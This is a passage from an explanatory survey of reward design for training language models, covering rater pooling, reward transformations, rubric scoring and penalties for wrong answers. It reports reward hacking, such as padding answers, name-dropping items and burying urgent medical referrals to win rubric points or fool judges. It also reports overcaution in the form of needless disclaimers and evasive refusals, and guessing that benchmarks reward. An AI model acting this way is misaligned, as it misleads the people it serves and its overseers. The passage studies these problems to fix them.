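The researchers compared online training, in which the assistant keeps writing new answers for scoring, with offline training on a fixed set of answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline versions. The humanline versions closed this gap using the same offline data. Humanline GRPO trained more than six times faster than online GRPO. In mathematics, a small Qwen model reached the same accuracy, 59.3%, when it generated new training answers 64 times less often.

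These savings are useful but weak evidence about human perception. In the instruction-following experiment, a reward model scored the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The method also worked on mathematics answers, which needed no judgement of human value, and this suggests that it may simply make training more stable. Liu and colleagues also assume that people distort probabilities for text in the same way as for money, and they list this assumption as a limitation.

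Humanline adds no extra weight on losses. The limits of 0.22 and 4.48 are reciprocals, so clipping allows probability to rise or fall by the same factor. The first change accounted for most of the benefit. It is also more relevant to raters' expectations, because the standard of comparison rises as the assistant improves. But that standard is the assistant's own recent behaviour, which may not match what any rater has come to expect.

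### Pooling raters with different weights

All these methods usually train on choices from many people. Suppose 60% of raters like background and forgive small errors, while 40% reject any answer with an error. Suppose also that a third answer, C, declines to give any dates. From best to worst, the first group ranks the answers B, A, C, and the second ranks them A, C, B. For simplicity, assume that raters always follow their own ranking when they choose.

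*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such a mixture ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result holds because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. In Xing's example, Y beat X because Y won 64% of votes on average and X won 60%.

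The result for A and B therefore depends on what else is in the preference data. The table also shows the result when D replaces C. D is a longer answer with two errors, and the first group likes it best while the second likes it least.

| Third answer in the data | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (declines) | 70% | 60% | A |
| D (more background, two errors) | 40% | 50% | B |

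The raters are the same in both rows, and 60% of them prefer B to A, but the reward model appears to put a large weight on accuracy in the first row and a small one in the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a pooled score as a summary of the sampling, the labelling and the loss function rather than a neutral human preference, and adds that DPO has the same problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates also matter, because each paraphrase of C would count as a separate opponent.

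Pooling also discards how strongly people feel, so a minority's high λ can disappear from the learned score. If the 40% thought an error ten times as bad, they would still reject B in every pair and the scores wouldn't change. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

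The order can reverse again if developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model, which Halpern and colleagues note many do. The model then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. With A, B and C in the data, B wins two and A wins one, so B scores higher. A scored higher under the original method because Borda count favours answers that few people strongly reject. Critics object that Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

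Raters who understand the method can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the 60% group claimed to prefer C to A, A's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and B would come first.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that when every group ranks a pair in the same order, the pooled score keeps that order. If all raters prefer an answer without an error to the same answer with the error, the reward model will learn that the error is bad, but it may get the size of the penalty wrong.

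A model can allow for some differences between raters. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give everyone the same reward function but multiply it by a factor that depends on information about the rater:

P(A over B) = σ(s_i × (r_A − r_B))

A large s_i describes a careful or expert rater, a small one describes a rater who chooses erratically, and a negative one describes a rater who tends to pick the worse answer. Including s_i helps when raters differ in how consistently they choose, but all raters with a positive s_i have the same trade-off rates, so the model can't represent the two groups in the example. A loss-averse rater could also be assigned a large s_i and look like a careful one, since loss aversion and care can each make every gap larger.

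Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm, without labeling which were which. The predicted range was widest for answers on which the two goals conflicted. In the Berlin Wall example, B should get a wide range of scores, so the trainer could see that raters disagree about it.

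## How can separate scores be combined so that a serious flaw is not averaged away?

A trainer can use separate reward models for conflicting goals, such as one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, instead of training one model on every kind of comparison. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number for each answer, so the trainer has to combine the two scores, usually by adding them and sometimes by multiplying each by a weight first.

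Suppose a user asks how to clean a badly stained bath. One answer covers every kind of stain but recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a toxic gas. It scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. A plainer, safe answer scores 0.5 on both. Both answers' scores add up to 1, so training on the sum does not favour the safe answer.

Doubling the weight on harmlessness breaks this tie, because the totals become −1 and 1.5. But a dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 5.5 would then tie with the safe one. The larger weight also doubles the reward for making a safe answer even safer, so an assistant could earn points by adding unnecessary warnings. To avoid both problems, an extra point has to matter a lot when a score is low and little when it is already high, which is possible with a curve but not with a fixed weight.

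### Curves that flatten above a threshold

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, put each score through the logarithm of the logistic function before adding:

total = ln σ(r_help − ref_help) + ln σ(r_harm − ref_harm)

Each "ref" is the score of a reference answer that is just good enough on that attribute. In the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the difference is the chance that raters prefer the new answer to the reference. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so if the two judgements are independent for a given answer, the total is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good enough on both attributes.

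If both reference scores are 0, the dangerous answer has a 95% chance of being helpful enough and a 12% chance of being harmless enough, so it has an 11% chance of being both. The safe answer has a 62% chance on each attribute and a 39% chance on both. The total scores are the logarithms of these combined chances, −2.18 for the dangerous answer and −0.95 for the safe one, so the safe answer scores much higher.

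Making the dangerous answer more helpful wouldn't let it beat the safe one either, because ln σ is never above 0, so the answer's total can't exceed −2.13, the value of its harmlessness term. Helpfulness can still make up for a milder flaw. An answer with a harmlessness of −0.4 would beat the safe one if its helpfulness were above about 3.3.

The method needs reference answers because Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero. Without them, adding 10 to every score would shrink the gap between the two totals to 0.0003. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and estimated the score that 85% of such answers fall below. The researchers chose these reference points themselves, and they may differ from what raters expect.

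Wang and colleagues also work out how the curve changes training. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both attributes, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The untransformed scores add up to 4.39 for both answers, so training on the sum doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other. With the transformed scores, and a penalty of strength 1 for drifting from the starting model, the balanced answer becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. The curve also reduces the incentive to perfect answers that are already good. Raising the rate at which an answer beats the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as likely under the untransformed score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

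The researchers tested this in 2024 on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The transformed sum did better than the plain sum at every strength of the drift penalty, according to an AI judge that was not used in training. Models trained on the plain sum usually got worse at either helpfulness or harmlessness.

### A curve with a kink

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a different curve, the Inada transformation. The name comes from the Inada conditions in economics, which describe a good that is extremely valuable to someone who has almost none and nearly worthless to someone who has plenty. With the settings that worked best in the experiment, the curve is:

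f(r) = ln(r + 1) when r is above 0

f(r) = 2r when r is 0 or below

A trainer can adjust the threshold (here 0), the penalty factor below it (here 2) and how quickly the curve flattens above it. The slope changes from 1 just above the threshold to 2 just below it, the same kink as in loss aversion with a λ of 2. But the researchers chose the penalty factor by trying several values and keeping the most successful, so it doesn't measure how raters feel about losses, and neither do KTO's weights.

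| Method | Dangerous answer (3, −2) | Safe answer (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Summed log-sigmoids | −2.18 | −0.95 |
| Inada transformation of both scores | −2.61 | 0.81 |
| Inada transformation of harmlessness only | −1 | 0.91 |

Totals are comparable only within a row. The last row is the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested, and it is much more lenient than the one above it. To tie with the safe answer, the dangerous one would need a helpfulness of about 122 if both scores are transformed, but only 4.9 if just harmlessness is. The tested version therefore increases the penalty for harm but still lets enough helpfulness outweigh it.

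None of these curves penalizes harm more than unhelpfulness, either. A refusal that scores −4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness would have a lower total than the dangerous answer in every row of the table. A trainer who wants the refusal to rank higher has to penalize harm more heavily than unhelpfulness, or use a separate rule.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the HH-RLHF data, and used models of the same size to score helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared answers from the model trained on transformed scores with answers from one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained on transformed scores won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. However, 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all of them and lost about 11%.

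The researchers also removed one part of the curve at a time. The win rates in this table leave out ties.

| Version | Wins on harmlessness | Ties | Wins on helpfulness | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and flattening | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Flattening only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Penalty only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Without the extra penalty, the model became very evasive and its helpfulness collapsed. This is surprising because a lighter penalty for harm should reduce evasion. The paper doesn't explain the result, so it needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that penalties prevent evasion.

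The version with only the penalty did about as well as the full curve. If ties count as half a win, its win rate averages 0.58 across the two attributes, compared with 0.565 for the full curve, so most of the benefit may come from the steeper slope below zero. The plain-sum model was also a weak baseline. When asked about hot dog toppings, it added that it was not a doctor and couldn't diagnose medical conditions, apparently because such disclaimers raised its harmlessness score. It is unclear how much the transformation would help a larger model, or one that had not learned this habit.

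### Adding up a rubric

The same problem arises when trainers score answers with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, often written for a single prompt. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the trainer adds up the weights of those that the answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide this sum by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

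Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid, a weight of 0.9.

A rubric for the Berlin Wall question might have four criteria:

- The answer gives 9 November 1989 as the date (essential, 1.0).
- It includes some background (important, 0.7).
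- It has a friendly tone (optional, 0.3).
- It avoids false dates (pitfall, 0.9).

Answer A, which is short and correct, scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. Answer B, which is friendly and detailed but has a wrong year, scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. B ranks higher even though avoiding false dates has the second-largest weight in the rubric.

A rubric can subtract points for a mistake instead of awarding points for avoiding it. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, does this. The usual formula divides an answer's net points by the total positive points available, then replaces any result below 0 with 0. If the rubric subtracted 0.9 points for the pitfall in the example, A would score 1.0 out of 2.0 and B would score 1.1, so B would still win.

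Negative points don't make a rubric loss-averse. An answer that makes the mistake ends up 0.9 points behind one that avoids it, whether the rubric subtracts 0.9 for the mistake or adds 0.9 for avoiding it. The floor at 0 can even remove a penalty, since an answer already at 0 loses nothing for another mistake.

The sign of a criterion's weight is also easy to get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues print two pitfalls with a weight of −1. If the judge reads them literally, the first correctly takes a point from a medical answer that "does not mention" a certain risk. The second says a chemistry answer "must not" make a certain false assumption, so an answer that avoids the mistake loses a point. Making both weights positive would fix the second but reward the omission in the first. In their main experiments, they used positive weights and phrased pitfalls as things the answer avoids.

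Removing the pitfalls did not change a trained model's HealthBench score of 37.2%. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls were too vague to be useful. A language model had written them, and it is hard to predict which mistakes another model will make.

### More weight on including than avoiding

Rubrics tend to put more weight on what an answer should include than on what it should avoid, partly because the facts it should contain are easier to list than all the ways it can go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, or for checking that a claim is true, had 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

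Training on the rubrics increased the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

As a result, answers became more complete but worse in other ways. In a medical experiment where a strong AI judge provided the rewards, three other models compared the trained assistant with the untrained one. They preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained assistant on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

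Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the weights encouraged the assistant to add material without checking it. They note that this evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether adding avoidance criteria would solve the problem.

### When easy points make up for a missed decision

The problem could also come from how a trainer combines the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by changing how the criteria are combined but not their wording. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics and used HealthBench to measure two outcomes. Coverage is the share of points an answer earns on the detailed criteria for its conversation. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find.

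Training on the usual weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. If a reminder to drink water earns about as many points as working out how urgent a case is, an assistant can raise its score far more easily by adding the reminder.

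To remedy this, the researchers sort the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the assistant meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, a small improvement on the third criterion raises the expected score 4.5 times as much as the same improvement on one of the others (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). In a sum with equal weights, the same improvement on any of the three would raise the expected score equally.

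The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how many points each edit gained or lost.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
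| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed its score by about 1 point, so the smaller numbers may be noise. But name-dropping clearly raises the sum, and the needless test lowers the score only under ProRubric, since none of the original criteria forbids it.

The researchers then trained the model with different versions of the reward:

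| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with all criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from a judge who sees the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

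Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing a word, whereas making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the weighted sum causes some of the loss. It doesn't show that strict rules are best, because partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as all-or-nothing groups. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results when the judge gave one overall score.

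All of the trained models still gave far less appropriate answers than the untrained one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this gap to adding the group scores together, which lets an answer make up for failing one group by passing another. But the version with all the criteria in one group, where this can't happen, did no better. Some of the loss probably comes from what the rubrics leave out, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

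The damage also depends on the task. In a comparison across four fields, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

### Gates, vetoes and dependencies

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a rule that can set the reward to zero for models that answer questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and the judge gives full, partial or no credit for each one. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum.

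A gate works only if the right criteria are treated as essential. If the only essential criterion is the date the Wall fell, answers A and B both pass, and B still wins by 0.69 to 0.66. If avoiding false dates is also essential, B scores 0.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, apply a veto to pitfalls instead. Their reward for visual questions combines a score for the final answer with a rubric score:

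reward = α × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × rubric score

A confirmed pitfall reduces both parts of the score to zero, so even a correct final answer gets no points if the explanation includes a listed mistake. Avoiding a pitfall adds no points. In the Berlin Wall example, the rubric part would be 0.50 for A (1.0 out of 2.0) and 0 for B. The judge doesn't see the image, so it can only catch mistakes it can recognise from the written criteria. If the assistant invents an object that no pitfall mentions, the veto won't apply.

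Models trained with either method scored higher than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Yu and colleagues' models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more across 15 benchmarks, and Tian and colleagues' model averaged 68.04 on general and academic questions, compared with 66.25. Both comparisons also changed other parts of the reward, so the gains can't be credited to the gate or the veto.

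*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less drastic method, which reduces the credit for a criterion when something it depends on is missing. For example, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if the evidence is false. Penalties can also be conditional. An answer should lose points for omitting a warning about medical uncertainty only if it gives medical advice.

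A language model can judge how likely it is that an answer meets criterion i, which gives a probability p_i. The method then adjusts this probability for each criterion j that i depends on:

q_i = p_i × [q_j + (1 − q_j)ρ] × …

The bracket appears once for every such j, and q_j is criterion j's own adjusted probability. The retention factor ρ is the share of credit that remains if the answer certainly fails criterion j. The researchers set ρ to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 when criterion i doesn't apply without j.

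Suppose the credit for background in the Berlin Wall rubric depends strongly on avoiding false dates. B certainly includes background (p = 1) but certainly has a false date (q_j = 0), so it gets only 20% of the 0.7 points for background, or 0.14. It gets all 0.3 points for tone, which doesn't depend on accuracy. B's total score is 1.44 out of 2.9.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.66 | 0.69 |
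| Gate, with only the 1989 date essential | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gate, with avoiding false dates essential too | 0.66 | 0 |
| Veto for pitfalls (rubric part only) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two groups: dates; background and tone | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Background depends on accuracy | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Four of the rules rank A first. The stricter gate and the veto give B no points for its merits, whereas groups and dependencies let it keep some despite its mistake. In training, those points let an assistant that often makes mistakes learn which of its flawed answers are better.

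### What strict rules cost

Many of these experiments use GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, the assistant learns nothing from that prompt. If only 5% of an assistant's answers pass a strict rule and the rest score 0, this will happen in 66% of groups of eight because no answer will pass. Adding up the separate scores instead might give a higher reward to an answer that came much closer to passing than the rest.

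*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this problem for the single-group version of ProRubric. About two thirds of its samples had identical rewards, which may be why it had lower coverage than the version with several groups. Partial credit reduces the problem, and in that study it lowered appropriateness by almost nothing.

Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails an answer on one criterion, a sum deducts only that criterion's points, but a gate can deduct everything. Yu and colleagues' judge assessed 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, even with only about three criteria per answer. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an answer met, and its mistakes were independent, a perfect answer would have only a 60% chance of passing a gate with ten essential criteria.

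These mistakes may explain why strict gates don't always beat a sum. Lv and colleagues compared strict gates, a sum and their own method on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The table shows each method's average score across the three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gate on dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Partial reduction of credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

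The strict gate scored lower than the sum for both models. The researchers argue that the gate is brittle when the judge is unsure, because a small change in one verdict can remove all the credit that depends on it. Reducing the credit gradually avoids this. But their method needs a list of dependencies for every rubric, and a missing or mistaken dependency would misallocate credit.

False passes cause a different problem, because training can teach an assistant to produce them. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the judge used in training said their assistant had newly learned to satisfy. When this judge was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, the share of these criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all false passes, the answer met only some of a criterion's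 several requirements.

That mistake matters especially for ProRubric, whose judge gives one verdict on the description of a whole group of criteria. If the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of the requirements, the answer gets credit for all of them, and the group no longer works as a strict rule. Asking the judge about each criterion separately would make this less likely, but would also give it more chances to fail a good answer by mistake.

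For some criteria, a program can make the final check. Yu and colleagues have a language model extract a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, without showing it the correct one. A program then compares the extracted value with the correct one. On answers designed to fool the judge, this reduced false passes from 21.2% to 18.0%, so the extraction step can still be manipulated. A trainer could use this method to check the year construction of the Berlin Wall began, but it would be much harder to write a program that checks whether a medical answer has buried an urgent referral.

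## Should the raters' weighting be kept, corrected or replaced by a rule?

Every method in the last section requires choosing numbers, such as the slope of a curve or the points an answer loses for a mistake. A trainer could take these numbers from the raters' choices, take them from those choices after correcting for the raters' known errors, or set them by some other standard. The best option depends on why raters weight flaws as they do.

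### The case for keeping it

The people who use an assistant bear the consequences of its answers, so their objections are a reasonable guide to how it should behave. If they mind a wrong date twice as much as they value a right one, they may be judging those consequences correctly. A wrong date in an essay may lose a student a mark, whereas a right one saves a minute of searching. A trainer who removed this weighting as a bias would make the assistant less useful to the student.

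Trainers who correct raters also rely on fallible judgement. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that ideas of rationality differ between cultures, and that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

Keeping the raters' preferences takes some work, because training can distort them. In online training, where a model labels the assistant's own new answers over several rounds, a feature with a small advantage at the start can gain more in each round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to prevent this in three steps:

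1. GPT-4o infers which features decided each choice in the original data. It picks one of five options for each of style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness.
2. A classifier predicts suitable features for new prompts. The researchers then adjust the predictions until each feature is as common as it was in the original data.
3. A language model turns the features into written instructions, which guide the assistant as it writes and compares new answers.

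After four rounds, the assistant's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 for a standard online method. It also won slightly more comparisons after a correction for length (15.2% against 13.1%). On a benchmark of human judgements, its agreement with people rose from 0.47 to 0.73 on harmlessness and from 0.63 to 0.81 on honesty, while the standard method's agreement fell on both.

However, the method preserves how often each feature decides a choice, but not how much weight the feature carries. A penalty for errors could double without changing the mix of features. The original comparisons also came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that the method preserves human raters' preferences.

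### The case for correcting it

Raters would probably reject some of their own weights if they knew where those weights came from. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed the errors in most of the flawed assertive answers. Someone who prefers such an answer without noticing its error hasn't chosen confidence over accuracy.

Training on choices like these can work against the raters' aims. In an earlier example, most raters missed that a year was wrong, so raters usually chose the wrong year over a response that declined to answer. A reward model trained on their choices would learn scores of about 1 for the right year, 0.4 for the wrong year and 0 for declining. An assistant trained on these scores would do best by always guessing, although every rater minds an error they notice twice as much as they value a correct fact.

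The argument is weaker for attributes that raters can see. Some of the preference for long answers may be a mistake, but far more PRISM participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. Before removing a weight, a trainer should have evidence that raters would reject it.

### The case for replacing it

Even attentive raters may ignore harm to other people. Chatbot Arena's voters usually preferred answers that complied with harmful requests, and the people those answers could harm had no vote. If the voters understood the answers but didn't count that harm, correcting their mistakes wouldn't help.

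Developers, experts or the public could set the weights instead, and publish them. Lambert and colleagues argue that an organisation that builds applications with RLHF must specify the ethics it used, and is accountable for whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. Outsiders can object to a published penalty much more easily than to a weight hidden inside a reward model.

The people who write the rules have limits too. A company may penalise embarrassing answers more than harmful ones. A doctor knows how dangerous a wrong dose is, but may not know how much risk a patient would accept to get a useful answer. Members of the public disagree with each other, so someone still has to decide how to combine their views. Replacing the raters' weighting with a rule therefore makes most sense when the harm falls on others or raters can't recognise it, and least sense for tone, which mainly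 affects the person reading the answer.

### A rule for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that doesn't depend on raters' tastes. Each question states a confidence threshold t, and the scores are:

right answer: 1

"I don't know": 0

wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)

If the assistant has a chance p of being right, answering earns this much on average:

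p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and at 0.9 it is 9.

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could gain points but never lose any. This rewards an assistant for bluffing.

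The rule also works in reverse. If a wrong answer is λ times as bad as a right one is good, answering has a positive expected value when confidence is above λ / (1 + λ). The table gives the thresholds implied by the estimates of loss aversion for money.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Where the number comes from | Answer only above this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most of the benchmarks | 0% |
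| 1.07 | Yechiam and Zeif's estimate of λ | 52% |
| 1.31 | Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's estimate | 57% |
| 1.96 | Brown and colleagues' estimate | 66% |
| 3 | Threshold of 0.75 | 75% |
| 9 | Threshold of 0.9 | 90% |

Even with the largest of these estimates, an assistant would answer when it had a one-in-three chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable for a question about the Berlin Wall, but not for one about a drug dose.

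Loss aversion concerns gains and losses of equal size, but a penalty of 9 can reflect unequal consequences, so it doesn't imply that anyone has a λ of 9. If a wrong dose does nine times as much damage as a right one does good, a patient with a λ of 2 would weigh the damage 18 times as heavily as the good and want the assistant to be 95% sure before answering. The trainer's choice between 9 and 18 again depends on whether the patient's loss aversion is a bias.

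Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold in the question instead, so that one model could adapt to many thresholds. They designed the rule for benchmarks, though a trainer could also use it as a reward. The rule penalizes all errors equally, so a date that is wrong by one year loses as many points as a date that is wrong by a century.

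Models may not follow a stated threshold exactly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, which without instructions answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula, it behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.6 times the reward for a right one. When the prompt stated a threshold and that threshold rose by 10 percentage points, the model needed about 15 more points of confidence to be equally willing to answer.

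Grading mistakes also do more harm when penalties are heavy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a right answer can fail an exact-match test because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points and the grader wrongly fails 5% of right answers. A right answer then scores 0.5 on average instead of 1, and the assistant should answer only when it is 95% sure. If the grader fails 10% of right answers, they score zero on average, and the assistant can't gain by answering.

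### Why choices alone can't decide

In an earlier example, a reward model matched raters' choices by scoring the right year 1, declining to answer 0 and a wrong year −2. These scores don't show what the raters really value. The table gives three explanations for the scores.

| Explanation of the choices | Real value of a wrong year, declining and the right year | Answer only above this confidence |
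|---|---|---|
| Raters judge the costs correctly | −2, 0, 1 | 67% |
| Raters exaggerate losses by a factor of two | −1, 0, 1 | 50% |
| Raters take in only half the cost of an error | −4, 0, 1 | 80% |

All three explanations predict the same choice for every pair, so collecting more votes can't show which is right. A trainer who accepts the first would keep the raters' weighting, while one who accepts the second would use a smaller penalty and one who accepts the third would use a larger one.

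Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given some planner. For example, raters who always choose correct dates might want wrong ones and always act against their own wishes.

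Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The absurd explanation, which reverses both the wants and the planner, is only slightly more complex than the sensible one. An even simpler explanation might be that raters want nothing and act out of fixed habit. To rule these out, a researcher needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

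Their proof allows any bias, however strange. In practice, few people would doubt that raters want correct dates, so the serious disagreement is between explanations like those in the table. A trainer can't settle it by adding a loss-aversion parameter, λ, to the reward model, because a good estimate of λ doesn't show whether the raters' loss aversion is a mistake.

Economists face the same problem. Reck and Seibold (2026) studied German workers, who treat the normal retirement age as a reference point when deciding when to retire. Their formulas for social welfare combine measured effects with an explicit judgement about whether the workers' attachment to that reference point is a bias. A trainer could similarly publish what an assistant would do with and without treating the raters' weighting as a bias.

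### Evidence that can help

A trainer can test for inattention by letting raters choose, then pointing out the error and asking them to choose again. If they switch, their first choice was a poor measure of how much they mind errors. If they keep the flawed answer, they probably value its merits more than they mind the error. But pointing to anything may give it extra weight, so the trainer should point out a merit in other pairs and compare how often raters switch. Raghunath and colleagues' study of medical chatbots suggests that even a short explanation can change many people's choices.

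Loss aversion needs a different kind of reflection. If a rater's choice changes with the assistant they used beforehand, the trainer could show the rater both choices and ask which one they stand by. However, the way the trainer presents the choices can affect the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about a decision problem after the researchers argued for one of the answers. It would be better to give raters arguments for both choices.

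Trainers could also measure what happens to people who act on an assistant's answers. If a right answer about a loan application saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes ninety, the penalty should be 9, whatever raters feel about errors. But treating every minute as equally important is another value judgment, and illness and embarrassment are much harder to quantify.

Experts can check whether an answer is wrong and how serious the error is. An audit can therefore show that raters overlooked a dangerous mistake, but not how much risk users should accept in return for a more helpful answer.

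### Correcting the data or the model

Once a trainer decides that a weight is wrong, the simplest correction is to change the labels, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed the votes against refusals. The trainer can also create new pairs that differ in one attribute.

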